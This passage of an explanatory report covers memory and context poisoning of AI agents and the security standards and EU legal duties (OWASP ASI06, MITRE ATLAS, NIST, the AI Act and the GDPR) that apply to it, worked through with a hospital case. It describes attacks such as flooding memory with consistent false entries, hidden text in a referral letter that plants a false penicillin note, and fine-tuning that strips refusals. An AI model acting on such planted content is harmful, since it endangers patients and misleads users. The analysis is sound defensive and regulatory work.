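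Comparing entries has a more obvious weakness: an attacker who plants many consistent false entries can make the genuine one look unusual. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that this defeats A-MemGuard. *MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, proposes examining the entries' metadata as well as their content, because coordinated attacks leave patterns there. The supplier-list rule is less exposed to this tactic, because even a hundred web pages that agree on the false account number don't add it to the firm's list. The attacker would have to get the list changed or persuade the bookkeeper to approve the payment.

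## Security standards and legal duties

Several organisations publish voluntary guidance that recommends many of these checks. European law is binding but less specific. It may require a company to keep a system secure or erase someone's data, and it mostly leaves the method to the company.

### OWASP's nine measures for memory

OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes free advice on software security, released a list of the ten most serious risks to AI agents on 9 December 2025. More than 100 experts contributed. The sixth entry, ASI06, covers Memory and Context Poisoning and recommends controls against it.

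In *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, Velida compares each of its nine guidelines with a health-tracking assistant he built. The table summarises the result.

| What ASI06 recommends | Velida's assistant |
|---|---|
| Encrypt data and give each account the least access it needs | Done |
| Scan new entries and the model's answers before saving them | Missing |
| Keep users, sessions and subject areas apart | Done for conversations, but sessions share one cache |
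| Accept only authenticated sources and keep sensitive data for less time | Sources authenticated, but conversations never expire |
| Record sources and look for suspicious updates | Records times and tools used, but raises no alerts |
| Stop the agent's own output from automatically becoming trusted memory | Doesn't save raw tool results, but saves answers |
| Test with attacks, keep snapshots and require human review of risky actions | Has version control and deletion, but no attack tests or snapshots |
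| Let unverified entries expire | Only temporary tool results expire |
| Require two signs of trust before using high-impact entries | Missing |

The guidelines leave a lot of room for interpretation. OWASP's example for the last guideline combines a provenance score with a tag showing that a person has checked the entry. Velida's sample code waives the tag for any message less than 24 hours old. New messages start with full trust, so a false one would pass both tests on its first day. A company could also scan every new entry and still store most false facts, as GhostWriter's milder attacks showed.

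OWASP also provides software for ASI06, called Agent Memory Guard. It screens everything an agent reads from or writes to its memory, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*.

Operators need separate guidance for fine-tuning. OWASP's *Development-time threats* treats biased fine-tuning and agent backdoors as forms of data and model poisoning. Its controls include a protected development environment, extra separation for sensitive data, and checks on where data and models come from.

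### MITRE and NIST

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* defines technique AML.T0080 as manipulating an agent's context to influence its answers or actions. The attacker can do this through memory or earlier messages in the same conversation. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* classifies the promotional notes that Microsoft found as an example of this technique, but calls it "Memory Poisoning".

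AML.T0080 classifies an attack but sets no requirements for operators. Different teams can use its number to label incidents and tests consistently. ATLAS lists controls separately. PromptRiskDB's *Memory Hardening*, part of an unofficial copy of the ATLAS data, describes one control, AML.M0031, which combines outside validation of memory updates, checks on retrieved entries before the agent acts, and a process for repairing poisoned memory. The control doesn't set a required detection rate or a maximum retention period.

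NIST's main publication on these attacks is the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. NIST describes it as voluntary guidelines for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems. It mainly classifies threats, but it also lists possible defences for each class and, as the OECD notes, assesses their limits. An operator can use it to decide which attacks to test for, but can't be certified against it.

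NIST is preparing control overlays, more specific instructions that adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to particular uses of AI. NIST (2026) planned a general report, 8605, and four others, including 8605B on adapting and using generative AI and 8605D on agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), a project page last updated in January 2026, listed no finished overlay. The series was still planned in May, when NIST presented it in *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026).

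### What Article 15 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, legally requires protection against poisoning only for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use, such as emergency patient triage. It can also qualify as a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale. Many medical devices fall into this second group.

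Article 15 requires a high-risk system to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, its protections must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on the training data or on pre-trained components. The duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that only uses the system, has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and monitoring the system.

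Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention persistent memory, but its broad duty to resist unauthorised changes to outputs probably covers false memory entries. Its wording on poisoning doesn't clearly cover them, because a memory entry is neither training data nor a pre-trained component. Article 15 also requires providers to control feedback loops in systems that "continue to learn" after release. It is unsettled whether this includes an assistant that stores new notes but keeps the same weights.

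The high-risk duties do not apply yet because amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Article 15 will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028.

### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

Since August 2025, the AI Act has imposed separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. They must document their models, publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attack.

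A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, published in July 2025, set an indicative threshold:

$$C_{\text{mod}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{orig}}$$

where $C_{\text{mod}}$ is the computing used for the modification and $C_{\text{orig}}$ is the computing used to train the original model. Both are counts of arithmetic operations. A common estimate is $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens.

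Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, so the threshold for that model is $2.1 \times 10^{24}$. A hospital that fine-tunes it on 20,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each, with three passes through the data, uses about $2.5 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or roughly 1/83,000 of the threshold.

If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other general-purpose model. A company that exceeds the threshold only has to meet the duties for its own modification, for example by documenting the new training data. The guidelines show how the Commission interprets the Act, but the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

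The threshold is a poor guide to security risk. Qi and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples, which took far less computing than the hospital's job.

A company far below the threshold can still become the provider of a high-risk system. Under Article 25, this happens if it changes an existing system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, or makes a substantial modification to a system that was already high-risk. An organisation that builds a high-risk system around a model and puts it into use under its own name is also a provider. It then has to comply with Article 15, even though another company remains the provider of the underlying model.

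### Security and erasure under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies whenever an organisation handles personal data, whether or not the system is high-risk. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, from a processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf. Article 32 requires both to provide security that suits the risk. It lists encryption and regular testing as possible measures but doesn't prescribe any particular defence against poisoning.

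The GDPR's definition of a breach includes unlawful alteration of personal data as well as disclosure. A planted note that changes a patient's recorded allergy could therefore be a reportable breach even if nobody outside the hospital sees any data.

Under Article 17, people can ask a controller to erase their data, for example because it no longer needs the data or they have withdrawn consent. The controller normally has one month to respond. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for records that another law requires the controller to keep.

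These duties are fairly easy to apply to a memory entry, because the controller can find, read and delete the entry and any copies.

It may be unclear whether trained weights contain any personal data to erase. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed this in *Opinion 28/2024*. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood of someone extracting that data from it or obtaining it through queries. Regulators must decide case by case, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The evidence can include tests for membership inference and extraction, and the use of differential privacy.

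The phone numbers recovered in the Enron experiments suggest that fine-tuned models could easily fail this test. A company therefore can't assume its adapter is anonymous just because nobody can read the weights.

If the weights do contain personal data, Article 17 has no general exception for data that is technically hard to remove. Retraining the model without the record is the clearest way to comply. The opinion leaves open whether approximate unlearning or filtering the model's answers would be enough. According to the opinion, a regulator may order a developer that has processed data unlawfully to erase the dataset or even the model.

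In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued instead that language models don't store personal data in their weights, so erasure requests can concern only a system's inputs and outputs. The Board's later opinion carries more authority across the EU, but it is not a court ruling.

Later rulings have not settled the question. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data, which has had names and other direct identifiers removed, isn't necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it. That depends partly on whether the holder can reasonably identify the people in the data. Although the case wasn't about AI, by the same reasoning an adapter might be personal data for a hospital that has the original letters but not for a company that can't link the adapter to any patient.

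Two courts have reached different conclusions in copyright cases about what model weights contain. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI, holding that song lyrics memorised in a model's weights were copies. A week earlier, the High Court in London had found that the weights of Stability AI's image model were not an infringing copy because they didn't store the images at issue. Neither court decided whether weights contain personal data under the GDPR, but the Munich judgment makes it harder to argue that weights never contain their training data.

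### A hospital with a fine-tuned model and patient memory

Suppose the hospital's assistant drafts discharge letters and stores notes about each patient, such as allergies and preferred language. A model provider supplies the base model, and a cloud host runs the fine-tuning job and stores the training file, the adapter and the patient memory. One company may fill both roles.

The hospital isn't the provider of a general-purpose model, because its training is far below the threshold. Whether the hospital has to comply with Article 15 depends on what the assistant is for. If the assistant only puts a doctor's decisions into a letter, it may not be a medical device. If it suggests doses, it probably is one and would normally need an independent assessment, which would make it high-risk. The hospital would then be the system's provider, since it built the system and put it into use under its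 own name.

The hospital could argue that its assistant isn't high-risk. A regulated product is high-risk only if it must undergo independent assessment, and EU medical device law exempts some devices that hospitals make for their own patients from that assessment. The rules may also change before 2028, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed that Article 15 no longer apply directly to medical devices.

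| Duty | Model provider | Cloud host | Hospital | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document the base model | Yes | No | No | – |
| Protect a high-risk system from poisoning | Give the hospital the information and technical access it needs | The same, for the services it supplies | Responsible for the whole system | Whether the in-house exception applies; how far Article 15 covers memory |
| Keep patient data secure | For any patient data it handles | For everything it stores or processes | Overall responsibility, including the choice of suppliers | How much protection against poisoning is enough |
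| Respond to a breach | Tell the hospital without undue delay if it is a processor | Tell the hospital without undue delay | Tell the regulator within 72 hours unless a risk is unlikely; tell patients if the risk is high | When a false entry counts as a breach |
| Erase a memory entry | Delete any copy it holds for the hospital | Delete every copy on the hospital's instructions | Decide on the request | Whether the entry is part of the medical record |
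| Erase a record from the adapter | Usually nothing | Retrain or delete the adapter on the hospital's instructions | Decide whether the adapter contains the patient's data | Whether anything short of retraining is enough |

The contracts can change some of these roles. If the model provider uses the hospital's letters to improve its own models, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. Health data has extra protection under the GDPR, and *Opinion 28/2024* doesn't cover how those rules apply to AI models. The hospital therefore can't rely on the opinion alone to justify training on patients' letters.

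Suppose hidden text in a referral letter makes the assistant save a note that a patient can safely take penicillin, when her medical record lists an allergy. The hospital should correct the note, find any letters that used it and assess whether this was a reportable breach. The cloud host may have to supply logs showing where the note came from. Once Article 15 applies, the hospital will also need to show that it took suitable measures against this kind of attack if the assistant is high-risk.

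If the same patient later asks the hospital to erase her data, national law may still require it to keep the official medical record. That doesn't automatically justify keeping a second copy in the assistant's memory. If her discharge letter was in the training data, removing her data from the adapter is harder. The hospital can test whether the adapter reveals her details, but failing to extract them doesn't prove that nobody else could. Retraining from the base model on the other 19,999 letters would be safer, if the hospital still has them and is allowed to use them.

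The hospital could avoid much of this problem by removing identifying details before fine-tuning and keeping facts about individual patients in persistent memory. The adapter would learn how the hospital writes its letters, and most erasure requests would concern memory entries that staff can find. Some identifying details might still reach the weights.
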